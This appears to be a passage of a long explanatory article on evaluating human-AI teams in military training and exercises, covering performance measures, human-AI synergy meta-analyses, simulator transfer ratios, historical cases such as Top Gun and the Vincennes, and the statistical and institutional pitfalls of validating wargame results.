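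The Pentagon's rules already allow this approach. The AI manual requires testers to combine live systems with simulation so that they can explore failures safely. In December 2025, GAO recommended going further by involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly with digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep matched to a real system. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to Senator Warren's office, the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

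A mistake by a human-machine team is harder to reproduce than a software fault. Suppose that at four in the morning, during a live exercise, the software wrongly labels a slow aircraft as hostile and the port's crew accepts the label. Engineers can replay the radar data to see whether the software repeats the error, but they can't retest the same crew, because its members now know the answer. They need to test other crews, some rested and some at the end of a long watch, and show the label to only half of each group. If rested crews make the mistake only when they see the label, the label is probably misleading them. If only tired crews make it, shorter watches may help more than new software. If no crew makes it, the engineers should ask the original crew what else was happening at the time.

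## Measuring whether the team improved and whether training transfers

A crew may improve during an exercise without getting better at its real job. Transfer of training is the effect that practice in one setting, usually a simulator, has on performance in another, usually the real job. Measuring it requires first deciding what counts as better performance.

### What to score

Six measures cover most of what matters to an air-defence crew.

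| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Missiles that reach the port; friendly aircraft shot down | Luck and the enemy's choices also affect it |
| Decision quality | Share of tracks the crew handles correctly, given what it could have known | Experts may disagree about the right answer |
| Time | Seconds from the software's label to the crew's decision | A crew can save time by not checking |
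| Workload | Operators' ratings of their effort | A low rating may mean that operators have stopped paying attention |
| Shared understanding | Whether every operator can name the mode the system is in | People may know the answer and fail to act on it |
| Recovery after a machine failure | Minutes until the crew is working normally again | Recovery from one kind of failure may not predict recovery from another |

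Time is the easiest to measure, and the DASH announcements relied on it heavily. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to decide about each track. Before training, it takes 40 seconds and gets 90 per cent of its decisions right. Afterwards, it takes 10 seconds and gets 80 per cent right. The crew is four times as fast but makes twice as many mistakes, and the extra speed doesn't help because it was already meeting the deadline. If the deadline were 20 seconds, the same change would be a large improvement, because before training every decision came too late. A better measure for telling these cases apart is the share of decisions that are both correct and in time, which falls from 90 to 80 per cent with the 60-second deadline and rises from 0 to 80 per cent with the 20-second one.

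Instructors need to time how long a crew takes to notice a failure separately from how long it then takes to get a backup working, so that they know which to practise. Suppose the tracks on the screen freeze at 10:00, the crew notices at 10:03, and it has a working backup at 10:08. Practice at spotting failures could shorten the first three minutes, and drills with the backup could shorten the other five.

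*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes an earlier search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning with a robot helped people understand the robot better but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

### Scoring a staff in a wargame

Outcomes are especially poor guides in planning, because a staff can produce a good plan through a bad process. Teo, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Measures for Assessing Command Staff Team Performance in Wargaming Training*, therefore recommend scoring how the team works as well as what it produces. Their paper covers the step in US Army planning where a staff talks through a course of action move by move, including the enemy's likely reactions. They propose six dimensions of teamwork, each with at least one example measure. Their model covers only human staffs, so the last column of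 the table adds a possible check for a staff that uses an AI planning tool.

| Dimension | Example measure from Teo and colleagues | Possible addition for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Count how often the chief of staff does what a leader should, such as assigning tasks and asking for contributions | Does the chief of staff assign someone to check the tool's plan? |
| Team cognition | Test whether members know one another's roles; ask questions about the situation during play | Can members say which information the tool lacks? |
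| Information exchange | Rate whether members share the information that each event calls for | Does anyone pass on a fact that contradicts the tool? |
| Communication quality | Count messages that break military conventions | Do members say which facts came from the tool? |
| Supporting behaviours | Count reminders and offers of help | Does someone take over the checking when a colleague is overloaded? |
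| Team orientation | Ask questions to see whether members share an understanding of why the team made its decisions | Can members explain why the team accepted or rejected the tool's plan? |

In one of Teo and colleagues' examples, an aviation officer chooses a helicopter route and needs the artillery officer to confirm that it is safe. An observer could record whether the artillery officer volunteered the information, gave it when asked, or never gave it. If the artillery officer never gave it but the helicopters still got through safely, the outcome score would not show the mistake.

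Averaging individual scores can also give a misleading team score. Teo and colleagues compare some teams to mountaineers, whose weakest member sets the limit for everyone. Suppose three of four operators know that the battery is in automatic mode. The team's average is 75 per cent, but if the fourth operator is the one who readies the launchers, the team score should be zero.

Teo and colleagues presented this as a working model for a future computer-based trainer, but they had not yet tested whether staffs with higher scores make better plans. They warned that teamwork and results rarely correspond exactly. The scores are more useful for choosing what to practise next than for ranking staffs.

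### Two kinds of gain

Even a good measure needs something to compare the team with. Let H be the score of the people alone, M the score of the machine alone and T the score of the team, all on equally difficult problems with the same time limit. Two gains are then possible:

- gain over people = T − H
- gain over the best member = T − max(H, M), where max(H, M) is the higher of the two scores

If H = 0.60, M = 0.80 and T = 0.75, the gain over people is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. The gain over the best member is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. The machine has helped the people, but on this measure it would have done better alone.

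Researchers call a positive gain over people augmentation and a positive gain over the best member synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a set of experiments that produced both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems of equal accuracy. Only the task differed:

| Task | People | AI | Team | Gain over people | Gain over the best member |
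|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. The figures fit that explanation. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, a team that always knew which to believe would score about 88 per cent on the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 per cent on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The bird team scored within five points of its limit, and the review team scored 19 points below its own.

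A negative gain over the best member does not always mean that people should leave the task to the machine. The law may require a person to decide, and a plain accuracy score counts a missed drone and a downed friendly aircraft as equal mistakes. As with the best of several DASH tools, the higher of two measured scores is probably a little too high by chance, so the formula slightly understates the team's gain. Suppose people, machine and team are all truly right 75 per cent of the time, and chance typically moves each measured score by five points. The higher of the people's and machine's scores will average about 78 per cent, so the team will seem about three points worse than its best member.

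The DASH-3 results include scores for people alone (H, 48 per cent) and the best tool alone (M, 97 per cent), but not for people using the tool (T). If a crew using that tool had scored 90 per cent, the Air Force could have reported a gain of 42 points over people alone, while a critic could have reported a loss of seven points against the tool alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each gain or loss by the typical spread of scores, a measure called Hedges' g. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of their best member. They did worse than that member when the AI was better than the people (−0.54) and better when the people were better than the AI (+0.46). Teams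 also did worse when choosing between fixed options than when creating something, such as a text.

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classified or predicted, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern seems to hold for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, in 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of their best member, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but their margins of error overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that teams have become worse.

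The result on the best member depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

Teams did better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. For the air-defence crew, this might mean letting the software sort routine airliners while operators concentrate on aircraft that don't answer. The evidence is only suggestive, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

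Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about trained teams. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. The typical study was one session of about 30 problems, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave any participants the correct answers as they went along.

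Those ten had somewhat better results. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, teams beat the best member by 0.30 on average, although the margin of error includes zero. When people received explanations without feedback, teams did worse than the best member by 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to trust. But none of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so the difference may have another cause.

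If feedback does matter, military exercises have an advantage over real operations because the organisers know the identity of every track. In a real operation, a crew that lets an unidentified aircraft pass may never learn what it was.

### Turning a score into learning

Crews usually get this feedback in an after-action review, where participants discuss what happened, why it happened, and how it differed from what they intended. A score shows only that something went wrong, so participants have to use the review to find the point at which a different action would have changed the result and agree on what to do next time.

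Suppose the port's crew fires at the damaged friendly aircraft and scores 0. In the review, the operator remembers that the label stayed "hostile" throughout. But the record shows the software changed it to "unknown" 12 seconds before the shot, while the operator was on the telephone. Knowing this, the crew can practise rechecking the label before firing, and engineers can make label changes easier to notice. Without the record, the crew might instead have concluded that it should trust the software less.

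Something similar happened on the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but recordings from the Aegis combat system showed that it had been climbing the whole time. An inquiry that relied on the crew's memories could easily have blamed Aegis for displaying the wrong altitude.

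A useful record contains every output and its time, the software version, the data the software had, what the screen displayed and what the operator did. For a language model, it should also include the full instructions and settings, because the model may answer the same question differently later. Engineers can then run the same situation through a new version and see whether the output changes.

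The record shows what was on the screen but not what the operator noticed. Instructors should ask operators what they remember before replaying the event, because the replay may replace their memories. They should also review some successes, since a crew can fire at a real missile without checking anything and still be right.

An instructor could test whether reviews help by giving half the crews a review while the others spend the same hour on another raid. All the crews would then face a new scenario. Without this comparison, an improvement after a review may only be due to the practice that came before it.

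### The transfer ratio

The usual measure of transfer from a simulator is the number of real-equipment hours it saves, divided by the number of simulator hours spent:

transfer ratio = (hours needed without the simulator − hours needed after it) ÷ simulator hours

If untrained crews need 20 hours on the real equipment to reach the required standard, and crews with 10 simulator hours need only 14, the ratio is (20 − 14) ÷ 10 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes on the real equipment.

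In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, Orlansky, String and Chatelier collected 34 such ratios from studies of flight training between 1967 and 1977. They ranged from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median of 0.48. A simulator with a ratio below 1 can still save money, because the median military simulator cost only 8 per cent as much per hour to operate as the aircraft, leaving aside the purchase price and staff pay.

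The ratio also depends on how long people spend in the simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple flight trainer. They counted the hours each student then needed in a light aircraft to pass the final flight test. The totals in the last column are based on hourly costs of $16 for the trainer with an instructor and $22 for the aircraft.

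| Trainer hours | Average flight hours | Transfer ratio | Flight hours saved per additional trainer hour | Total cost per successful student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The first three trainer hours saved more than five hours of flying, while the last four saved about 40 minutes. Another trainer hour pays for itself only if it saves at least 16 ÷ 22 = 0.73 flight hours, and Povenmire and Roscoe estimate that the savings fell below this threshold between the fourth and fifth hours. Training students with 11 trainer hours cost slightly more than training students who never used the trainer, even though their transfer ratio looks fairly good.

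The averages include only students who passed, and the pass rate was 93 per cent in the three-hour group and 59 per cent in the 11-hour group. Chance could explain the gap, but if slow learners were more likely to drop out of one group, that group's average would be misleadingly good. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 11 hours in the same type of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about seven in this one. That difference may also be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspect it arose because the trainers were new in 1969 and the instructors had since lost their enthusiasm. Armed forces that test an AI tool in its first months could see a similar novelty effect.

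The usefulness of a transfer ratio for a human-machine team depends on the standard the team must meet to finish training. If a crew passes by processing sixty tracks in two hours, a simulator that teaches it to accept every label the machine assigns will have an excellent transfer ratio. The standard should therefore also test whether the crew relies on the machine appropriately. For some skills, such as not shooting down friendly aircraft, the ratio can't be measured because crews can't safely learn them by trial and error on real equipment.

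### Negative transfer, fading skill and updated models

A ratio below zero means that practice made people worse at the real task. Trainers call this negative transfer. At −0.4, ten simulator hours would add four hours to the training needed in the aircraft. This can happen when a habit that works in the simulator causes errors on the real equipment. For example, if a simulated battery always starts in semi-automatic mode, operators may learn to bring the launchers to ready without checking the mode.

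Skills also fade without practice, and the ones a crew needs when its software fails are likely to fade first, because the crew rarely uses them while the software works well. A ratio measured on the last day of a course doesn't include this loss. If the crews in the earlier example, who saved six hours through simulator training, need three extra hours of refresher training six months later, the net saving is three hours and the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To measure fading, trainers should test different crews after one, three and six months, because each test gives a crew practice that could affect its later results.

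An updated AI model can turn a good habit into a bad one overnight. Suppose the port's crew has learned to check only the ten slow, low-flying tracks, where most of the software's errors fall, and an update then halves the number of errors but moves most of them:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ten slow, low tracks | 40% | 2% |
| Error rate on ten fast, high tracks | 4% | 20% |
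| Error rate on the other forty tracks | 4% | 2% |
| Average number of errors | 6 | 3 |
| Errors among the ten tracks the crew checks | 4 | 0.2 |
| Errors the crew misses | 2 | 2.8 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but the crew misses more of them. Even a crew that checked ten tracks at random would miss fewer, 2.5 on average. This invented example assumes that the crew catches every error it examines, but it shows why better overall accuracy is not enough to approve an update for a trained crew.

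With the continually learning systems that worry Loper and Sitterle, a crew's habits could go out of date even without an official update. One precaution is to run the same recorded tracks through the old and new versions, tell crews where errors now occur, and test a few crews before everyone switches. If the Pentagon does adopt new models within 30 days of release, it will have to do this quickly and often.

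### Top Gun and the air war over Vietnam

The best-known evidence that realistic practice helps in war comes from US Navy fighter pilots. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that from 1965 to 1968, US aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft to them, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The US Air Force had achieved 13.9 to 1 in the last year of the Korean War. The Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out what had gone wrong, and he blamed unreliable missiles and poorly trained crews.

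The Navy then set up its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun, whose first class graduated in April 1969. Students trained against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, whereas Air Force pilots trained only against aircraft like their own. Top Gun students also learned to favour the more reliable of their two missiles. More than 200 graduates had returned to the fleet by mid-1972, shortly after the air war resumed. CNA's *TOPGUN Turns 50* gives the Navy's kill ratio as 2 to 1 before the school opened and 12 to 1 in the last years of the war. CNA, a research organisation, has worked with the school almost continuously, so it has an interest in the school's reputation.

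The improvement is large, and pilots achieved it in combat rather than in a simulator. But the school was only one of several changes:

- **Missiles.** HistoryNet reports that industry and government made the missiles much more reliable after the Ault report.
- **Other training.** The report also called for more air-combat training in all the fleet's fighter units, as Australian Aviation notes, so pilots who never met a Top Gun graduate may have improved too.
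- **Radar control.** Navy ships told pilots where the MiGs were, and the Navy gave the controllers extensive training in directing air combat.
- **The enemy.** More than three years passed between the two campaigns, and the North Vietnamese pilots and their tactics may have changed.

Comparing the Navy's change with the Air Force's over the same years would remove the effect of anything that influenced both services. According to Angevine, both recognised that their pilots needed better training, but only the Navy changed it in time to affect the war. The comparison still wouldn't isolate the school's effect, because the Air Force also used different heat-seeking missiles and kept a four-aircraft formation in which two of the pilots were not expected to fire. Its fighter squadrons also trained mostly for ground attack, with more than 100 ground-attack flights for every six air-combat flights.

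Exchange ratios also vary widely when losses are few. A ratio of 12 to 1 might mean 24 victories and two losses, and two more losses would cut it to 6 to 1. Better training very probably helped the Navy, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the school.

Tests can be poor predictors of combat performance, as they were for the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile used in the same war. Developers' tests produced kill rates of 80 to 90 per cent, and operational tests predicted a 71 per cent hit rate. From 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, or 8 per cent. Angevine explains that nearly all the test targets were drones flying straight at high altitude, many with artificially strong radar returns. Testers had also looked after the missiles carefully, and blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test. HistoryNet notes that on aircraft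 carriers, frequent take-offs and landings battered the missiles before crews fired them.

### The National Training Center and the Vincennes programme

The US Army's best-known example is the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where visiting units fight a resident force that specialises in playing the enemy. After the 1991 Gulf War, many officers credited the centre with preparing their units for the quick ground victory over Iraq. But those units also had better tanks and night sights than the Iraqis, and weeks of bombing had weakened the Iraqi forces before the ground attack. No comparable force had skipped the centre, so the victory is weak evidence of what the training added.

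Such centres are probably better at finding weaknesses than at proving that training has fixed them. Teo and colleagues report that the Army's combat training centres have consistently listed wargaming among the tasks units find difficult. That may be because earlier training did not fix the problem, or because new units keep arriving with it. Staff typically move to other teams after training, so a team's score at the centre may not describe any team that exists a year later.

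The Vincennes shootdown led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. It studied how teams in a ship's combat centre share information and support one another when time is short and the situation is unclear, and how to train them to do both better. The programme influenced later methods. Teo and colleagues cite it among the sources for their six dimensions, and Joan Johnston, one of those colleagues, had co-written a paper connecting the programme's research with the Vincennes.

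The training's effect on real decisions is much harder to establish. Researchers can measure whether trained teams do better in a simulated attack, but volunteers in a simulator know that no airliner is at risk. The Navy also changed more than its training after 1988, so better displays or procedures could explain an improvement at sea. A lack of further shootdowns proves little, because they are rare. If such a mistake happened on average once every 20 years without any new training, the chance of none in the next 20 years would still be 37 per cent.

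All three examples involved people learning to work with complicated machines, but none involved software that changes as quickly as today's AI systems. They support realistic practice in general, but they do not show that any particular exercise will teach a crew when to overrule an AI system.

### From the exercise to real work

None of the experiments and exercises on human-AI teams described above followed teams into real work to see whether their training had helped. The DASH results cover only the events themselves, and the fighter pil

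 results cover only the simulator session. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Armed forces may have unpublished studies of these longer-term effects, and researchers in medicine or aviation may have followed teams for longer.

Povenmire and Roscoe randomly assigned students to different amounts of training, then measured them in a real aircraft against a fixed standard. A hospital could do the same with doctors who read scans with an AI system. Half would practise on cases with seeded errors. Months later, once further tests had shown which patients were ill, the hospital would compare the two groups' decisions.

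Maven is probably the Army's best opportunity to measure whether training transfers, because soldiers practise with it at Scarlet Dragon and also use it in real operations. The Army could record how often operators check or reject the system's output in both settings, and whether later evidence shows they were right. It would also have to record every software update in between, since operators might behave differently only because the software changed. In war, evidence of what a target really was may never arrive, or may be available only for cases that somebody complained about.

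## Why exercise results are hard to validate

Suppose the port's air-defence software gains a function that predicts where each track is heading, and crews with the function stop more missiles in an exercise than crews without it. Their commander wants to know whether it would also help in a war. NATO's 2022 report on analytical wargaming sets four requirements for answering such a question:

- Participants can use the new capability.
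- Organisers can detect a change in the results.
- Organisers can isolate the cause of the change.
- The result relates to real operations.

The same ideas appear in a 2006 international guide to military experiments, which Kass helped to write. Two Australian defence researchers, Bowden and Williams (2013), in *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation*, call the guide the standard for judging defence experiments. The guide counts everything except the link to operations as internal validity, whereas Bowden and Williams use that term only for isolating the cause. The labels matter less than meeting all four requirements. For example, a perfectly controlled trial is useless to the commander if the crews never learned to work the new function.

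### Using the capability

Crews often use new software for the first time at the exercise, or arrive with too little practice, like the unit that tested the Patriot upgrade after missing its own training targets. The usual remedy is to train every crew to a fixed standard beforehand. The organisers should decide which crews get the new function only after all crews have reached that standard. If they decide earlier and some crews then drop out, the groups with and without the function may no longer be alike.

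A wargame may represent the capability being tested with only a paragraph of text. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes the International Crisis Wargame, which tests whether cyber operations make nuclear war more likely. Some groups of players learn that they can break into the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system has a weakness, some both, and some neither. They get this information from a two-page intelligence handout. If players overlook it, all the groups are playing the same game and the comparison is meaningless. If the organisers draw attention to it, players may guess what the researchers are looking for. The designers compromised by handing it out with the other papers and allowing time to read everything.

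A crew may also know how to use a new function and decide not to. Imagine that ten crews receive the prediction function and ten don't. Six of the ten switch it on and stop 80 per cent of the missiles on average, while the four that leave it off stop 60 per cent. The crews without the function stop 70 per cent. The organisers should report the average for all ten crews that received the function, which is 72 per cent, because the gain of 2 points shows the effect of providing the software. Comparing only the six users with the crews that had no choice would show a gain of 10 points, but the users may be better crews. The organisers should then ask the other four why they left the function off.

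### Detecting a change

Scores vary from crew to crew, so a small difference between two groups may be due to chance. The number of crews a trial needs depends on the size of the real difference relative to the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. In this example, crews without the function average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Average with the function | Difference in standard deviations | Crews needed in each group |
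|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.8 (large) | 26 |
| 75 | 0.5 (medium) | 64 |

With these numbers, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power) and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. Each group needs about 16 ÷ d² crews, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations, so halving the difference quadruples the number of crews.

Few exercises can provide 52 crews, let alone 128. With six crews in each group, the chance of detecting even the large difference is only about 24 per cent. A trial this small can also exaggerate the differences it does detect, because with 12 crews a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 1.3 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.8, every significant result will overstate it by at least 60 per cent. An organisation that runs many small trials and publicises the successes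 will therefore exaggerate what its software can do, even if it conducts every trial honestly.

Organisers sometimes try to make up for a shortage of crews by giving each one more problems. If six crews solve 20 problems each, there are 120 scores, but they are not 120 independent pieces of evidence, because a strong crew tends to do well on all its problems. Statisticians measure this with the within-crew correlation. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences between crews account for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores. The equivalent number of independent scores is:

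total scores ÷ (1 + (problems per crew − 1) × correlation)

For six crews, this gives 120 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 120 ÷ 6.7, or about 18 independent observations. An analyst who treated all 120 as independent would report a margin of error that is too small by a factor of 2.6.

| Crews | Problems per crew | Total scores | Equivalent independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 18 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 20 |
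| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 |

Giving six crews five times as many problems adds almost no information. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same crew, their effective sample size cannot exceed 20 (6 ÷ 0.3), however many problems they attempt. Spreading the same 120 problems over 24 crews triples the information but requires training and transporting 18 more crews.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. Software that fails in 5 per cent of raids has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 simulated raids without a failure (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so 60 raids without a failure show with about 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 raids without a failure. The raids also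 have to differ from one another as real ones would, because 60 replays of the same attack show mainly that the software can handle that attack.

Some researchers have dealt with the shortage of data by running the same wargame many times. By 2021, groups of four to six players had played the International Crisis Wargame more than 100 times, with over 500 players in total. If the groups were divided equally among the game's four versions, each version would have about 25, which is nearly enough to detect a large difference between two versions but far too few to detect a medium one. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a group uses nuclear weapons, it takes about 39 groups per version to tell a 20 per cent rate from a 50 per cent rate. The researchers can get about 50 groups on each side by comparing all the groups that could break into the enemy's system with all those that couldn't.

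A crossover design, in which every crew works both with and without the new function, requires fewer crews. Each crew is compared with itself, so differences between crews matter less. If crews' scores with and without the function have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a medium difference takes 34 crews in total instead of 128.

### Isolating the cause

When the same crews are tested twice, practice can affect their second score, as it may have done in DASH-1. A proper crossover therefore has half the crews start with the software and half without it. In the following example, the prediction function adds 8 points and practice adds 5.

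| | First session | Second session | Apparent gain from the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the crews | Without it: 70 | With it: 83 | 13 |
| The other half | With it: 78 | Without it: 75 | 3 |

The average of 13 and 3 is 8, which is the right answer. But the method fails if crews learn something from the function that they keep using after it is removed. If that adds another 4 points to the unaided score of 75, the second group's apparent gain falls to −1 and the average to 6. The more crews retain from using the function, the more a crossover will underestimate its benefit. Separate groups avoid this problem but need many more crews.

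Randomly assigning crews to groups doesn't guarantee that the groups are equally able. If organisers divide six crews into two groups of three at random, the three best crews have a 10 per cent chance of ending up together. Organisers can reduce this risk by ranking the crews on an earlier exercise, pairing crews of similar ability and tossing a coin within each pair.

Umpires may also cause results to differ. Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157* that they often work in a hurry and out of sight, with their own teaching or research goals, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. A lecturer who wants officers to worry more about nuclear escalation may rule differently from a researcher who wants to measure how often it happens. AI umpires may be less influenced by personal agendas, but they can also give different rulings on the same move.

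Designers can remove the umpire altogether. In the International Crisis Wargame, players respond once to a mild version of a crisis and once to a severe one, and their first response has no effect on the second situation. Facilitators read from a script and may not add to it. Every group therefore faces the same problems, but the game lacks the link between decisions and consequences that most definitions of a wargame require. Schechter and colleagues accept that the design suits narrow questions about immediate responses better than questions about how a crisis escalates.

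*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy game about three fictional nuclear-armed countries. Every action in SIGNAL has a fixed cost and fixed consequences, so nobody has to judge the result. The researchers built it to test whether players become more willing to use nuclear weapons when they have smaller or more precise ones. Thousands of people have played it, as a board game or online. The online version records every move and message automatically, whereas note-takers at a board game miss some of what players say to one another.

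Fixed rules stop an umpire from favouring one group, but they still contain assumptions. For example, if ten missiles attack a port, the rules might assume that each has the same independent chance of being shot down, and that the port stays open if no more than two get through.

| Assumed chance of shooting down each missile | Chance that the port stays open |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 68% |
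| 90% | 93% |

Running the model 1,000 times would measure each result to within about three percentage points. But the choice of assumption changes the result by 76 points, and more runs would not show which assumption is right. Analysts can report results for a range of values, as Tecott says campaign modellers do, but they have to choose the range. Before the Vietnam War, few analysts would have chosen a range that included the Sparrow missile's eventual success rate of 8 per cent.

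Judges can also affect the results if they know which plans came from software, as may have happened in DASH-3. In blind scoring, an assistant hides the source by retyping all the plans in one format and removing the names. The style may still reveal the source, so the organisers should ask the judges to guess where each plan came from. If half the plans came from the tool and the judges guess 30 out of 40 correctly, the scoring was not blind, because luck alone would do at least this well only about once in 900 tries.

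The same method can't hide the software from the crews that use it. Those crews may try harder because they know they are testing something new, or because the developer is sitting behind them. Giving the other crews an equally new display without the prediction function would help separate the effect of the function from that of novelty.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by running too many significance tests. If they compare crews on 20 unrelated measures and the function has no effect on any of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one comparison will look significant. Testing after each of five equal batches of crews, and stopping as soon as a result is significant, also raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5 to about 14 per cent.

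The remedy is to write down the hypothesis, the main measure and the number of crews before the exercise begins. Analysts can still report surprises, which are often the most useful result of an exercise, but they then need to test them with different crews. Military exercises seldom allow this, because the next exercise usually has a different scenario and new priorities.

### Relating the result to operations

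Wargamers usually have no real war to check their results against, and even one war would provide little evidence. If a series of games puts a port's chance of surviving an attack at 70 per cent and the port then falls, the games may still have been right, since they gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance. It would take nearly 50 comparable attacks to tell reliably whether the chance was 70 per cent or no better than even.

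Analysts can check parts of a game, such as a radar's range or the time crews take to reload a launcher. They can also run the model from the starting conditions of a past battle and see whether it produces something like the real outcome. Neither check helps much in predicting how an enemy will behave in a future war with weapons nobody has used before.

Players also know that they are in a game. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) expect people to behave more realistically in wargames than in surveys (greater ecological validity), because players can be real officials, have to persuade one another, and face the consequences of their decisions within the game. Tecott, who reviewed the paper, replies that wargames may still not be realistic enough. It is a leap to assume that players behave as leaders would when a decision could kill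 millions of people.

The designers of the International Crisis Wargame report that players were heavily invested in the outcome, but people can take a game seriously and still be braver in it than in real life. Players also know roughly when the game will end, so on the last afternoon they may fire missiles that a real commander would save for the following week. Organisers can hide the finishing time or score players on the forces they have left, but they can't create the fear of being responsible for real deaths.

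Experimental wargames also simplify the world, which makes their results harder to apply to real crises. The International Crisis Wargame takes place between "Our State" and "Other State", which have equal economic and military strength so that no imbalance can affect the result. Real rivals are hardly ever equal, and the game can't show whether the weaker side in a crisis is the one most tempted to strike first. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off in SIGNAL, where they gave up battlefield realism and discussions among professional policymakers to keep the game simple enough to establish causes.

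An AI system's capabilities may change between testing and use. Flying 299 two-hour raids one after another would keep a simulator busy day and night for 25 days. The Pentagon's target is to adopt new models within 30 days, so testers would barely have time to show that one version fails in fewer than 1 per cent of raids before troops received it. Using ten simulators at once would shorten the test enough to meet the target, but the next version would need its own test. Testers can save time by concentrating on situations where the old and new versions give different answers. They still have to repeat some of the others, because crews may respond differently to the same answer if it arrives faster or with a new explanation.

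### Sponsors and secrecy

An exercise can meet the technical requirements and still mislead if the people paying for it need a particular result. In 2002, the US armed forces held Millennium Challenge, a three-week, $250 million exercise with 13,000 participants. It was supposed to test a new, more networked way of fighting. According to the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5* (2020), the enemy side under retired Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper was so successful that the organisers restarted the game with rules that favoured the US side.

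A restart can make sense for training, because troops learn nothing from an exercise they have already lost. But as a test of the new way of fighting, the most informative result was the loss that prompted the restart. Anything the US side achieved afterwards was poor evidence, because the organisers had removed the opponent's best moves.

In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) examined how wargames come to mislead the people who commission them. Their working group of experienced wargamers borrowed three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce the result exactly. The group considered all three clearly present in military wargaming, but stressed that they do not prove anyone has cheated.

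The group's remedies include making sure the home side can lose and having an independent board review everything from the assumptions to the final report. It would also let sponsors play the enemy, but never the home side or the umpire. The same ambition that causes the problem would then give sponsors a reason to look for weaknesses in the concept.

The group's advice on sponsors is harder to follow. The group suggests keeping the design as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will listen, without letting those preconceptions drive the game. Its working definition of a valid wargame also requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid, so a sponsor could invalidate an unwelcome result by refusing to believe it. Acceptance affects whether a game is useful, but it should not be used to judge whether the game's findings are true.

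Secrecy makes these problems harder to discover. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, Reddie writes that organisers often collect data only incidentally, withhold them from outsiders, and treat a game's design as intellectual property. Other researchers then cannot repeat the game or check whether the conclusions follow from what the players did.

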